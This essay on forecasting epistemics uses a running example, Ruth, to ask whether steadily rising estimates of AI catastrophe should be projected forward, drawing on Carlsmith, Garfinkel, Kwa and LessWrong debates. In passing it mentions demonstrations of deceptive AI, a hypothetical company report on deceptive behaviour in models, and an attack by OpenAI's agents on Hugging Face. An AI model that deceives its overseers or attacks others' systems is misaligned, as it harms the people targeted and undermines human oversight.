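Yudkowsky's remarks contain a boast as well as an argument. If other people keep moving towards his position, that seems to show that he was reading the evidence better all along, and perhaps that they should join him now. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the LessWrong user Jotto999 objected that this isn't a track record. Jotto999 wrote that to earn that kind of prestige, a forecaster must put forecasts on record beforehand, state them as probabilities, make them clear enough that people will agree on what happened, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Apart from a couple of bets, Yudkowsky had published little that met those standards.

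Yudkowsky replied that he had made a prediction. In April he had asked what the forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again. By 12 May, about a month later, it had moved a similar amount in the same direction. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

Eli Tyre, another commenter, answered that a question like Yudkowsky's is too easy to reinterpret. If the forecast hadn't changed for three years, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, and everybody would probably have forgotten the tweet. Tyre didn't say that Yudkowsky would have done this. But a prediction shouldn't get much credit for coming true if its failure wouldn't have been publicly counted against it.

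A commenter called artifex objected instead that the prediction was too easy. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on Metaculus's question about general AI would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years *later* in the same period. The two predictions are compatible because the median jumps around, and both came true. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 when artifex reported back.

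Anyone who had projected the shortening trend from July would have had the direction wrong by September. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since a crowd that updates too slowly can also be noisy, and a two-month reversal is weak evidence about the long run. But it does mean that predicting another five-year shortening, without a date or probability, was of very little use.

The participants also disagreed about whether the forecasters had been slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, thought Yudkowsky was rude but right on this point. Much of the May shift came after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could handle language and play video games. Kokotajlo said that Gato only combined components that researchers had published in the previous few years, so the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier.

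David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained why he hadn't updated sooner. The question required one system to do both kinds of task, and he had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one. Researchers might have been able to do it for years before somebody tried. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. If that was his real reason, he learned something in May that he couldn't have worked out from the published components, so his eight-year jump wasn't a late reaction to old evidence. Some of the other forecasters may well have been slow to update, but you can't tell from the movement of the median whether they were.

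Rob Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky in the thread, made a weaker claim than Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky had written the previous December that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050", and the Metaculus forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger thought this deserved a small update in Yudkowsky's favour, though smaller than if he had published a full set of probabilities. This seems about right. Yudkowsky made the statement before the crowd moved towards it, but "well before 2050" covers many possible forecasts.

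Being vague about your own estimate can also count against you, because other people will fill in the missing number. In a later argument about Cotra's report, Yudkowsky said his old reply to her had been that neither of them knew when such AI would come, but that if she insisted on a direction of error, her timelines were too long. A critic answered that he had implied more than that. The critic inferred from a bet, a tweet and Yudkowsky's choice of which forecasts to attack that his median for AI capable of destroying humanity was 2028 to 2030. The critic said that Cotra's forecast will have turned out better than Yudkowsky's if such a system arrives after 2037. You can be right that somebody's estimate is too high and still be further from the truth yourself, and going "all the way" carries the same risk.

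Lewis had a more general reason to distrust people who see the crowd move towards their view. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. An overconfident forecaster gives each event a 99% chance. As the news comes in, the crowd moves towards his estimate on nine of the ten, so he seems to be consistently ahead of it.

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. In the version Lewis uses, the crowd gets 0.180 and the overconfident man gets 0.196, because his large loss on the tenth question outweighs his small gains on the other nine. If only four or five of the questions have been settled, he may not have had that loss yet, and everybody else will seem to have been too slow.

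AI catastrophe is an especially bad subject for that story, because the question won't be settled while anyone is around to check who was right. When Ruth goes from 2% to 10%, she moves closer both to someone who has said 99% for years and to someone who has said 15%. The first person can feel vindicated at every step, but Ruth's revisions so far are no reason to prefer either estimate to the other.

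Yudkowsky's question about the forecast in three years' time suggests a fairer test. Someone who thinks a crowd is sluggish could predict, for many questions, what probability it will give on a certain date, and then compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of simply predicting no change. Someone who has really spotted a sluggish crowd should beat the no-change prediction. If the crowd is updating correctly, though, nobody with the same information can beat it on average, measured by squared error. The overconfident man in Lewis's example would do worse than the no-change prediction, because he expects the crowd to go to 99% and one time in ten it goes to zero.

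## Other causes of a steady run of revisions

Ruth's series of 2%, 5% and 10% would look the same whether she was updating too slowly, making no mistake, or making the opposite mistake.

If she is sluggish, her evidence already supports a higher figure (64%, by the shaky calculation in odds), and she should go further.

But suppose she used to expect AI progress to stall, and thought a stall would make AI harmless. She gave a 60% chance to a stall by 2024 and, if that didn't happen, a 50% chance to a stall by 2026. Progress didn't stall by either date. Her estimate should then have risen from 2% to 5% (2% ÷ 0.4) and then to 10% (5% ÷ 0.5), so she should leave it at 10%.

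Or suppose she read a frightening article and multiplied her odds of catastrophe by 2.3. A month later she read a second article that only retold the first, and she multiplied her odds by 2.3 again. Her estimate rose from 2% to 4.5% and then to 9.7%, which she rounded to 5% and 10%. This is *double counting*, and she should go back to 4.5%.

Someone should clearly go further when their low estimate depends on one specific obstacle and that obstacle is overcome, a case that *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes. For example, a man is 90% sure that AI systems will never carry out plans lasting months. He thinks the risk is negligible if he's right and 50% if he's wrong, so he says 5%. If a system then carries out such a plan, he should move to 50% that day. If he instead goes to 10%, then 20%, then 30%, disputing every step, Leahy's slogan is good advice for him. He also knows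 where to stop, because 50% was already his estimate if he turned out to be wrong, so he doesn't need to extrapolate from his past estimates.

### When a steady rise is correct

The same post describes a person whose estimate should rise steadily. She thinks either someone will solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) at a random time, or AI will cause a catastrophe.

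The post leaves out numbers, but they are easy to supply. Say there is a 50% chance that the solution arrives within ten years, with every moment in the decade equally likely, and that doom follows if it doesn't. Her p(doom) starts at 50%. As years go by without a solution, she can rule out the possibility that it would have arrived by now. After t years, the possibility that it is still to come has shrunk from 50% to 50% × (1 − t/10), while the possibility that it never comes is still 50%. So:

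p(doom) = 50% / (50% + 50% × (1 − t/10)) = 1 / (2 − t/10)

If she writes down her estimate at the start and after each of nine years without a solution, she gets 50%, 53%, 56%, 59%, 63%, 67%, 71%, 77%, 83% and 91%. She never revises downwards, and her steps get bigger.

She hasn't broken conservation of expected evidence. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the solution arrives in the first five years and her estimate falls to zero, and a 75% chance that it doesn't and her estimate rises to 67%. The average is 0.75 × 67%, or 50%.

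Suppose she notices the trend after five years and jumps to 100%. She has then ruled out a solution that still has a one in three chance of arriving in the second half of the decade. If she instead keeps following the evidence correctly and the solution arrives in the tenth year, her estimate will have climbed above 90% by then, moving away from the truth the whole time.

The direction of the drift depends on what she thinks could happen. A comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes someone who is also at 50% but thinks doom could strike at any time in the next ten years and not after. His estimate falls by about a tenth of a percentage point each quiet week, on average, and reaches zero if he survives the decade. So two people who agree today and see the same uneventful news can move in opposite directions until one is certain of doom and the other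 of safety, without either reasoning badly.

It's unclear how many worried people resemble the woman in the ten-year model. One reader of *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* doubted that many people with a steadily rising p(doom) consider alignment research when they revise, and thought they were mostly surprised by what machines can do. If so, the model doesn't justify their steady revisions, because they aren't reacting to the absence of a solution. It wouldn't justify Ruth's either if she only raises her number after product launches.

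Sound estimates can still drift one way, as they did for asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025. The asteroid is between 40 and 90 metres wide, and on 29 January the European Space Agency (ESA) estimated a 1.2% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA (2025) warned at the time that such figures often rise before they drop to zero. Its estimate rose to 1.8% by 6 February and to 2.8% on 18 February, a record for an asteroid of more than 30 metres. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the figure, and within a week it was 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

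As ESA explained on the day of the peak, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere in a region of space in 2032, and the Earth took up a small part of that region. As new observations shrank the region, the Earth filled a larger share of it, so the probability of a collision rose. The probability fell sharply once the region no longer included the Earth.

Anyone who extrapolated from the rise in the estimates from 1.2% to 1.8% to 2.8% would have updated in the wrong direction. But ESA had good grounds for calling the rise normal, because it knew the geometry and had seen estimates for earlier asteroids follow the same pattern. People who study AI risk have no such series of past cases. Even for the asteroid, the rise was only partly predictable, since by Carlsmith's 1/x rule a sound estimate of 1.2% has at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 2.8%.

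### How far a correct rise can go

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested an example to Carlsmith that illustrates the limit. You are in a boat on a river, and you're 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is, the waterfall has a 10% chance of being big, which would kill you, and a 90% chance of being small, which you'd survive. So your chance of dying is 80% × 10%, or 8%.

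You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your credence will then rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, your credence will drop to zero. So you will probably become more worried about something you think is unlikely to happen. This is an exception to Carlsmith's view that growing steadily more worried is a red flag.

However, the missing sign can add only two percentage points. If your estimate is 50% when you pass the one-mile point, you need another explanation. You may have learned something surprising about the size of the waterfall, or your 8% may not have been what you really believed.

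Grace's other example is a long car trip, planned for 3 pm, that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. Your credence that you'll have an accident today gradually rises as 3 pm approaches and the trip is still on, but by at most a ninth of its starting value. Once you are driving, it falls as less of the journey is left.

Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI lead to a steady run of revisions. Suppose someone thinks that very advanced AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of doom if it does, and that nobody will get good evidence about the size of that risk beforehand. She should expect to grow more worried as AI advances, then calmer once it has arrived and everyone is still alive.

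The assumption that you get no good evidence beforehand matters a lot. In the river example, suppose half of all big waterfalls are loud enough to hear from a mile away. You pass the one-mile point, see no sign and hear nothing. Beforehand, the probability of a big waterfall you couldn't hear was 4%, and the probability of a small one was 72%, so your chance of dying is now 4 in 76, or about 5%. That is lower than the 8% you started with, although you now know there's a waterfall. (The other 4% of the original risk was the chance that you would hear a roar and know you were going to die.) Carlsmith expects AI to give at least some early clues. The more clues someone expects, the less she can attribute a rising estimate to the approach of powerful AI.

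Ruth can use this to check her own numbers. If she went from 2% to 10% only because she became sure that powerful AI is coming, she must have started out thinking it was at most 20% likely, since 2% ÷ 0.2 is 10%. If she had thought it was 70% likely, becoming certain would have taken her only to 2.9%, and something else would have to explain the other seven or so points.

Lewis gives a more general reason to expect steady runs, but it doesn't help her. In his example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning re-election. Since the forecaster thinks Macron will probably win, he expects that the next news will probably be good for Macron. Good news might raise his estimate to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, so if good news is twice as likely as bad, his expected estimate stays at 60%. Credences therefore tend to drift towards whichever outcome already looks more likely,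 and a credence of 10% usually drifts down.

Runs of revisions can also look more avoidable in hindsight than they were. If AI progress is fast, someone who doesn't yet know whether it is fast or slow will revise in the same direction many times as she finds out. A LessWrong reader replying to Carlsmith made a similar point about anyone learning about a slow-moving process. The reader cited the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, who discuss charts in which financial markets seem to revise their interest rate expectations predictably.

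### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an AI company publishes a report on deceptive behaviour in its models. Ruth's colleague Martin thinks such a report is three times as likely to appear if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of three. He starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

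Estimates can also keep rising because someone counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a man who starts at 10% hears about one report from three people, none of whom mentions where the news came from, and he treats each conversation as a separate discovery. Each conversation triples his odds, so he goes from 10% (1 to 9) to 25% (3 to 9), then 50% (9 to 9), then 75% (27 to 9). He should be at 25%, because there is only one report, but anyone who projects the trend will tell him to move to 90% now.

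He could find the mistake by imagining that the company withdraws the report, which should put him back at 10%. If his first thought is that he'd still be at 50%, because he would have lost only one of his three reasons, he has counted the report more than once.

A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* raised this possibility with a subtler example. You keep hearing that more people have come to believe something in a technical field where you can't judge the evidence yourself. The commenter says each announcement should move you a little, because each person may know something. But if they all found the same evidence at different times, your many small updates will probably overshoot, and the commenter advises rolling back some of the updating.

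How far to roll back depends on how much evidence the other people added. If two of Martin's three friends had read the report critically and found it sound, their agreement would be some evidence. If each friend's agreement should multiply his odds by 1.2, he'd be at about 32%, which is above 25% but far below 75%.

This matters for AI risk because many people rely on other people's opinions as evidence. Carlsmith suggests that someone whose p(doom) rose while AI progress stayed on trend may have been picking up other evidence without noticing, such as the rest of the world starting to agree. That could be right, but it could also be Martin's mistake on a larger scale if the rest of the world has been reading the same few essays. People also disagree about which way such evidence points. Another commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* became slightly less worried on seeing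 everyone else "finally freaking out", presumably because frightened people might do something about the problem.

### Reacting again to what you have priced in

People who follow the anticipation argument can also double count by updating on a model before its release and then updating again when it comes out, as though the release were news.

If the man in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example has done the calculation and moved to 42%, he should move to 50%, and no further, when GPT-6 turns out scary smart. Lewis points out in a footnote that you should still update on evidence you expected, as long as you weren't certain of it. The man's 42% allowed for a 20% chance that GPT-6 wouldn't be scary smart, which he can now rule out.

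Before he did the calculation, his gut estimate would have been 10%, and seeing the model would have raised it to 50%. That change multiplies his odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. The model will probably startle him just as much now that he has written down 42%. If he reacts the same way and multiplies his new odds by nine, he ends up at 87%.

His numbers imply that he thought a scary smart GPT-6 was 95% likely in the futures that end in doom and 69% likely in the others. The correct multiplier is the ratio of the two, about 1.4. He expected such a model in most futures of both kinds, so seeing one is only weak evidence about which kind he is in.

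People who account for a model in advance and then react afresh at its launch don't always make this error. It depends on how they use the reaction. Suppose the man looks at GPT-6, asks himself how likely doom now seems, and answers 50%. He has used his reaction as an estimate, and 50% is the figure he said he would reach. If he instead adds the increase in his fear to his earlier number, he counts the model twice. This mistake is easy to make because people notice a change in their fear more readily than its level. If he makes it again at the next launch, he'll be at 98%.

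He can protect himself by writing down the 50% in advance and going no further unless he can name something about the release that he didn't expect. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. It uses "time horizons", the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete half of the time. The author had predicted that time horizons would be about four times longer on big, easily checked programming tasks than on a standard set of tasks, but they turned out to be about twenty times longer. Because the prediction was on record, the author was able to count the difference between four and twenty as the error.

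Ruth could also double count by taking the advice of both her friends. Suppose she updates now on what she expects the next model to show, and goes from 10% to 20%. The friend who looks only at her past estimates now sees 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which looks like an even stronger trend, and tells her to keep raising her estimate. But she saw no new evidence between 10% and 20%. She only updated early on some evidence she expects to see, so if she projects that step forward, she will count the same model twice.

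### Going too far

*Overcorrection* is moving past the credence the evidence supports while trying to fix sluggish updating. It can be hard to notice because it often seems to work, as it did for the overconfident man in Lewis's ten-event example. Going from a sound 90% to 99% lowered his total squared error by about 0.18 across the nine events that happened, but raised it by 0.34 on the one that didn't.

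A forecaster whose estimates really are too low can still do worse by overcorrecting. Under the Brier score, moving from 90% to 99% improves the score only if the events happen more than 94.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two figures. In general, overshooting by more than the original gap is worse than not moving at all.

That leaves little room for error for the sluggish forecaster, who was at 31.1% when her evidence supported 40%. If she had correctly recognized that she was updating too slowly but misjudged the ratio between her steps as 0.8, she would have overshot to about 49% and been no closer to 40% than before.

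There is also a reason to expect that learning more about AI risk will usually lower estimates of it. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) considered risks that at first seem as though they might threaten human survival. For the most plausible of these, he thinks it reasonable to start with a credence of around 10% that the risk is major. Anyone who starts there and could get much clearer about the risk should therefore expect, with about 90% probability, to end up less worried.

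Garfinkel's historical example is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s feared would soon bring disaster. He thinks a person who had just heard of *The Population Bomb* might reasonably have put the chance that overpopulation was a major risk at 10%, though in hindsight it wasn't.

In a comment, he compares risks to two slot machines, each with a 90% chance of being a dud. You can't see the payouts. One machine has a model number, so you can ring up the manufacturer, and the other has no markings at all. You will most likely find out that the first machine is a dud and stay at 10% on the second. You'd then be more optimistic about the second machine only because you couldn't investigate it. Garfinkel thinks misaligned AI may rank so high among people's fears for the same reason. Climate scientists have models and records of past changes in temperature, but in 2022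 people studying AI risk relied mostly on abstract arguments, rough analogies and the behaviour of systems that might be quite unlike future ones. (They have more to go on now, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.)

Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational, and it doesn't mean that Ruth should lower her estimate today, which would be the newspaper mistake in reverse. Her 10% already accounts for both the 90% chance of relief and the 10% chance of finding out that the danger is real. But his argument makes it harder for her to accept a projection. If she moves to 64%, she has to believe that a full understanding of AI is more likely to confirm her fears than remove them, and her three past estimates hardly seem enough to show that.

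A reader replying to *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* used Garfinkel's reasoning to cap today's estimate. The reader could think of a great many things that might provoke the reaction "hm, maybe that could be a huge threat", and expected to dismiss about 99% of them later. Suppose dismissing a risk means going down to 1%, and suppose the rest all turn out to be certain doom. Then the credence to start with is:

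0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = about 2%

So a vague feeling of alarm can't justify 10%, though the reader allowed that continuing worry among people who have thought hard about a risk could. Garfinkel replied that he had meant only the few most plausible risks, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations.

Anyone who accepts Garfinkel's 90% can run the same check. If relief would leave Ruth at 1%, bad news would have to take her to 91% for the average to be 10%. If bad news would take her only to 40%, her estimate should be about 5% today.

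People who are already very worried may not accept the 90%. Garfinkel says that his argument doesn't apply well to those who find the existing case for doom nearly decisive. Another reader thought that AI systems more powerful than humans were worrying enough in themselves, and that 50% might not be an unreasonable starting estimate if such systems arrive. Someone who starts at 50% is no more likely to get reassuring news than bad news.

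### Working out which cause applies

Ruth can best find out what, if anything, went wrong by writing down what she learned before each revision, when it became available and where it came from. If she revised her estimate in 2026 because of a result she already understood in 2023, she was probably slow to update. If two of her revisions came from the same report, she should undo one of them. If each revision followed an event she couldn't have counted on, she may have been right all along. However, her memory may not be good enough for this, and she may more easily remember the events that make her look sensible.

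Ruth can also ask what would have lowered her estimate, and by how much. The woman waiting for a solution to alignment can answer easily, since a solution would take her estimate to zero. If Ruth can't think of anything that would have reassured her, her rise can't be the correct kind, because a correct rise needs a possible fall to offset it. But naming something doesn't prove that her rise is correct, since someone who updates too slowly could name the same event.

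The sizes of Ruth's revisions are only weak evidence of their cause. In the simplest cases, a sluggish updater's revisions shrink, those in the ten-year model grow, and a person who keeps counting the same report multiplies her odds by the same factor each time. Ruth can't distinguish these patterns from three rounded figures, because different histories can produce the same 2%, 5% and 10%.

The total size of her climb isn't conclusive either. By the 1/x rule, a person with sound credences has at most a 20% chance of going from 2% to 10%. That is low enough to be worth looking into, but if a hundred sensible people start at 2%, as many as twenty could reach 10% without making a mistake. Those twenty are also the most likely to talk about how their views have changed.

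Some of the movement may come from mood. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well with AI, and on others he has trouble remembering why he was worried. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. If Ruth's three estimates depended only on her mood, they would still come out in rising order one time in six.

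Ruth could better judge whether a run of three estimates means anything if she asked herself for one more often. A reader replying to Carlsmith worked out how rarely a sound credence should swing back and forth. A credence of 20% should have at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a credence of 30% should have at most a seven-eighths chance of falling to 20%. Ten such round trips in a row should therefore happen less than half a percent of the time. If Ruth's estimate makes a round trip like this every week, she shouldn't read much into any three of her figures.

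A better test needs many questions with known answers. Lewis recommends checking calibration, meaning whether the things a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Sluggish updating should show up as well-calibrated first forecasts followed by increasingly underconfident ones. Double counting should instead make later forecasts too confident. A sound forecaster's estimates should be well calibrated at every stage, however steadily they moved.

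No one can run that test on p(doom) itself, but Ruth could run it on questions about AI that will be answered within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a certain benchmark. But she might be slow to believe that AI is improving and quick to believe each new story that it is dangerous. In that case, she would go wrong if she used her record on benchmarks to correct her p(doom).

If she still can't tell, she can average over the possibilities. Say she gives a 50% chance to having been right all along, 25% to sluggishness and 25% to double counting. Her estimate should then be:

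0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 64% + 0.25 × 4.5% = about 22%

That is more than double her current figure, and nearly all of the increase comes from the 64%. That endpoint is very sensitive to her latest estimate, so the average is too. The average would have been about 12% if she had last said 9%, and about 32% if she had said 11%.

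## The case for ignoring the trend and estimating afresh

Ruth could also ignore her old estimates. On this view, 2%, 5% and 10% were three attempts at a hard question, and neither their level nor their direction is much evidence about the answer. She should look at what she knows about AI today, including what she expects from the next model, and write down whatever figure that supports, even if it is 3% or 40%.

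### The potato president

Carlsmith uses the rules of probability to criticise people's estimates, including his own, but he also warns against applying them too zealously. He imagines a questioner demanding to know someone's probability that the next president will be an actual potato. The person says it's very low, but the questioner insists that a Bayesian must have a number. The person offers one in 10^50, the questioner calls that stupid, and the person tries one in 10^40. The questioner then objects that the estimate has grown ten-billion-fold within seconds and asks what evidence can have arrived in the meantime. By the 1/x rule, the person should have thought such a rise almost impossible.

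None did, but the victim hasn't mishandled any evidence either. The 1/x rule connects today's credence to a list of the credences a person might later hold, with a probability for each, and the victim had no such list. The victim meant "don't be silly" both times, and the gap between the two answers shows only that people have a poor feel for powers of ten. One of Carlsmith's readers asked whether a potato president is more likely than a big lottery draw landing on the smallest possible number. That comparison would have helped the victim more than being asked for a figure did, because lotteries have known odds.

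Carlsmith thinks p(doom) is much more meaningful than this, and that its rough size is worth arguing about. Ruth's 10% is presumably somewhere in between. She could give reasons for it, and she would object if somebody reported it as 60%, but she has probably never worked out what estimate she would give after each thing that might happen. Even Carlsmith, who calculated his 5% from six probabilities, called it a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" in the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

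When someone's p(doom) fails a consistency test, she may have responded badly to evidence, or one of her figures may have been only a rough expression of her view. The trend argument works only if every figure was an estimate she actually held. If Ruth's 2% was just her way of saying "unlikely", the step from 2% to 5% doesn't show how much her view changed, so nobody can extrapolate from it.

### Saying "oops"

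An old estimate can also make a new one too low. Carlsmith imagines somebody who once accepted Thorstad's figure of one in five million. This person then sees alarming demonstrations of deceptive AI and laboratories run by AI systems, and 20% starts to seem about right. Carlsmith advises against settling on a lower number just because the old figure made such a millionfold rise almost impossible. The old figure may have been much too low, in which case it's best to say "oops" and move to the right one.

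Probability theory supports him. Either the old figure was sound and something has happened that it gave at most a one-in-a-million chance, or at least one of the two figures is mistaken. People make mistakes about hard questions far more often than one time in a million, so a mistake is a much more likely explanation.

The size of the jump doesn't show which estimate is wrong, though. Carlsmith allows that the earlier self may have been tracking evidence that the later self has forgotten, or that the later self may be skittish. So it helps to ask why the old estimate was so low. If the reasons were bad, the old estimate deserves no further weight.

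The advice to estimate afresh applies equally to people who are nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope, and to people whose worry is fading. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a fall in p(doom) from 5% to 1%. Another fivefold drop would give 0.2%, but it would be odd to recommend that estimate just because the last revision was downwards. A commenter asked the better question of why the considerations in the post added up to a fall from 5% to 1% at all.

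### Is any number worth having?

If Thorstad is right to doubt that anyone can usefully estimate AI risk, Ruth's fresh number will be no better than her old ones. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to an argument he finds among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. When a critic says that a claim about the future is implausible and has little evidence, the longtermist replies that it must have at least a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake. One of his examples is the claim that AI poses a large near-term existential risk that people can reduce. Thorstad wants detailed arguments for such claims instead of "manufactured probabilities".

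He points out that anyone can invent terrible futures. In one of his, everyone ends up more or less tied to a chair, listening to Christmas carols forever. He would give this less than one chance in 10^100. He argues that most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. The probability of each should therefore start near zero and rise only with evidence.

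The post criticises the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also said the carols weren't remotely as credible as the hypothesis he had been discussing.

Thorstad is right that Ruth can't create support for a claim by writing 10% next to it. But his point about competing claims works best against detailed stories. "AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2100" covers a huge number of different stories, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Each can be very unlikely without the sum being small. (His one in 10^100 also has something of the potato about it.)

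Yudkowsky, who scorned other people's predictable revisions, also has doubts about these numbers. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes him as saying that people with the same p(doom) may have wildly different models of the problem, and that forcing intuitions into such figures may harm one's thinking. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. If he's right, projecting a series of p(doom)s is risky too, because Ruth may have used a different model when she said 5% than when she said 10%.

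A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thinks anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have models that give at least a rough probability of one. The commenter mainly complains that people use "p(doom)" for different events. This could also create a false trend. If Ruth was thinking of extinction when she said 2% and of any AI takeover when she said 10%, she may not have changed her mind.

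### Why the same person gives different numbers

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) also cites experiments in which people gave different probabilities for the same event when asked more than once, though they had learned nothing in between. Their answers varied most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Ruth's figures, all at 10% or below, may therefore be steadier than those of someone near 50%. But even a variation of two or three percentage points matters a lot when the estimate is 2%.

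Katja Grace suggests that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at a time, which would explain much larger swings. Suppose Ruth knows two alarming facts that should each triple her odds of catastrophe, and two reassuring facts that should each divide them by three. Her estimate would be 10% without any of these facts. Since they cancel out, it should also be 10% with all four.

If she can think about only two of the four facts on any given day, there are six possible pairs. Four of them contain one fact of each kind and leave her at 10%. The alarming pair multiplies her odds by nine, from 1:9 to 9:9, so she says 50%. The reassuring pair divides her odds by nine, to 1:81, so she says about 1%.

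If the pairs come up at random, she may happen to say 1%, then 10%, then 50%. There is a five in six chance that her next estimate will be 10% or lower, but a friend who projects the trend will tell her to go to about 90%, because her odds have grown about tenfold each time. After a run of noisy estimates in one direction, the latest is often extreme, and the next is more likely to fall back than to continue the run.

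In a footnote, Carlsmith wonders whether the average of such estimates must still obey the usual Bayesian rules. In this example, the woman's daily estimates average about 15%, but the four facts together support 10%. She'd do better to write down all four facts and consider them together.

The facts she thinks of probably won't be random, either. After a startling product launch, people around her will be discussing the alarming facts. A series of launches could then raise her estimate by reminding her of things she already knew, and her friends would see a trend.

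Conversations can have the same effect. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, admitted in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his debate with Tsvi, that his timelines had depended heavily on whom he'd talked to last. After talking with Tsvi or Sam Eisenstat, his median time to superintelligence was decades. After talking with Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau, it was less than ten years. Anyone who had asked him for a figure after he talked with Tsvi, and again after he talked with Kokotajlo, would have recorded a large revision that reflected his choice of company more than any news about AI.

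But Demski also says his timelines were getting shorter on average over those years, and he gives reasons. OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, made him think the leading labs could switch methods when their existing ones stopped producing progress. The *AI 2027* report persuaded him that AI systems could lag in some abilities and still be on course for superintelligence. So a series of estimates can be very noisy and still contain a real trend. To separate the two, he could compare what he said after two conversations with the same person, a year apart.

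### How often should a sound estimate move?

Some movement in an estimate is healthy. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculated how much to expect. He imagined a p(doom) that starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%.

The calculation uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The estimate begins at 0.5 and ends at either 0 or 1, so the variance of its final value is 0.5², or 0.25. Each one-point step has a variance of 0.01², or 0.0001. If the estimate obeys conservation of expected evidence, the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the final value. So, on average, it needs 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 steps. For a starting credence p and steps of size s, the general formula is:

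average number of steps = p(1 − p)/s²

This gives 1,600 one-point steps from 20%, 900 from Ruth's 10%, and 99 from 1%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, someone who starts at 50% should move by a point almost five times a week, and Ruth nearly twice a week.

A commenter called Lawrence objected that these averages can mislead. From 1%, there is a 50% chance that the first step goes to zero and ends the process, and the average is 99 because a few runs are extremely long. The average also depends heavily on the size of the steps. If each piece of evidence moves the estimate by ten points, an estimate that starts at 50% takes only 25 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. The man at 50% who thinks doom could come at any time in the next ten years, but not after, will probably never have more than one week in which his estimate changes by more than a point.

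Kwa replied that a few big shocks don't rule out many small moves. The S&P 500 share index often moves by 1% in a week, but it moves by 10% only a couple of times a decade.

The two of them ended up agreeing on quite a lot. Some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks, and others don't. Either way, they advise against trying to make a certain number of updates, because people do better to think about the question itself than to fixate on individual news stories. (Whether frequent small revisions make forecasts more accurate is a separate matter.)

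The formula can still show when an estimate moves more than evidence is likely to explain. One reader's p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a sound estimate should move that much about 100 times before the question is settled, or roughly once every five weeks over a decade. The reader concluded that this was "too much" updating and attributed most of it to changes in reasoning rather than new facts.

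### What a fresh estimate can miss

The weakness of starting again is that Ruth will make the new estimate with her old habits. Suppose all four of her facts in the earlier example were alarming, and together should take her from 10% to 90%. If she can still think about only two at a time, she will always say 50%, whichever two they are. Her estimates will look steady but will all be far too low.

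Using the same method again can repeat an error too. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland worried that the way Carlsmith's report breaks down the risk may push everyone who uses it towards low numbers. The report estimates how likely each step towards catastrophe is. Lifland thinks it might be better to ask how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If six probabilities are each 10% too low, their product will be 47% too low. Choosing six new probabilities in the same way won't correct the error.

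Haste causes similar trouble. *Update more slowly!* describes a woman who claims to be psychic and correctly predicts three coin flips. An observer might decide that she is psychic, that she got lucky, or that her coin has two heads. With five minutes' thought, the observer could come up with several more explanations. Perhaps she has practised flipping coins a certain way, or lied about how they landed. Someone who only shifts probability among the first few explanations assumes that the right one is already among them. Ruth could make the same assumption every time she estimates the risk afresh, if she always starts from the same two or three stories about how AI might go.

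Her old numbers are therefore useful evidence about how she forms estimates. If she finds that she missed something available to her both when she said 2% and when she said 5%, she has probably missed something this time too. That is a reason to recheck the new figure and perhaps raise it, but it doesn't justify projecting the trend to 64%.

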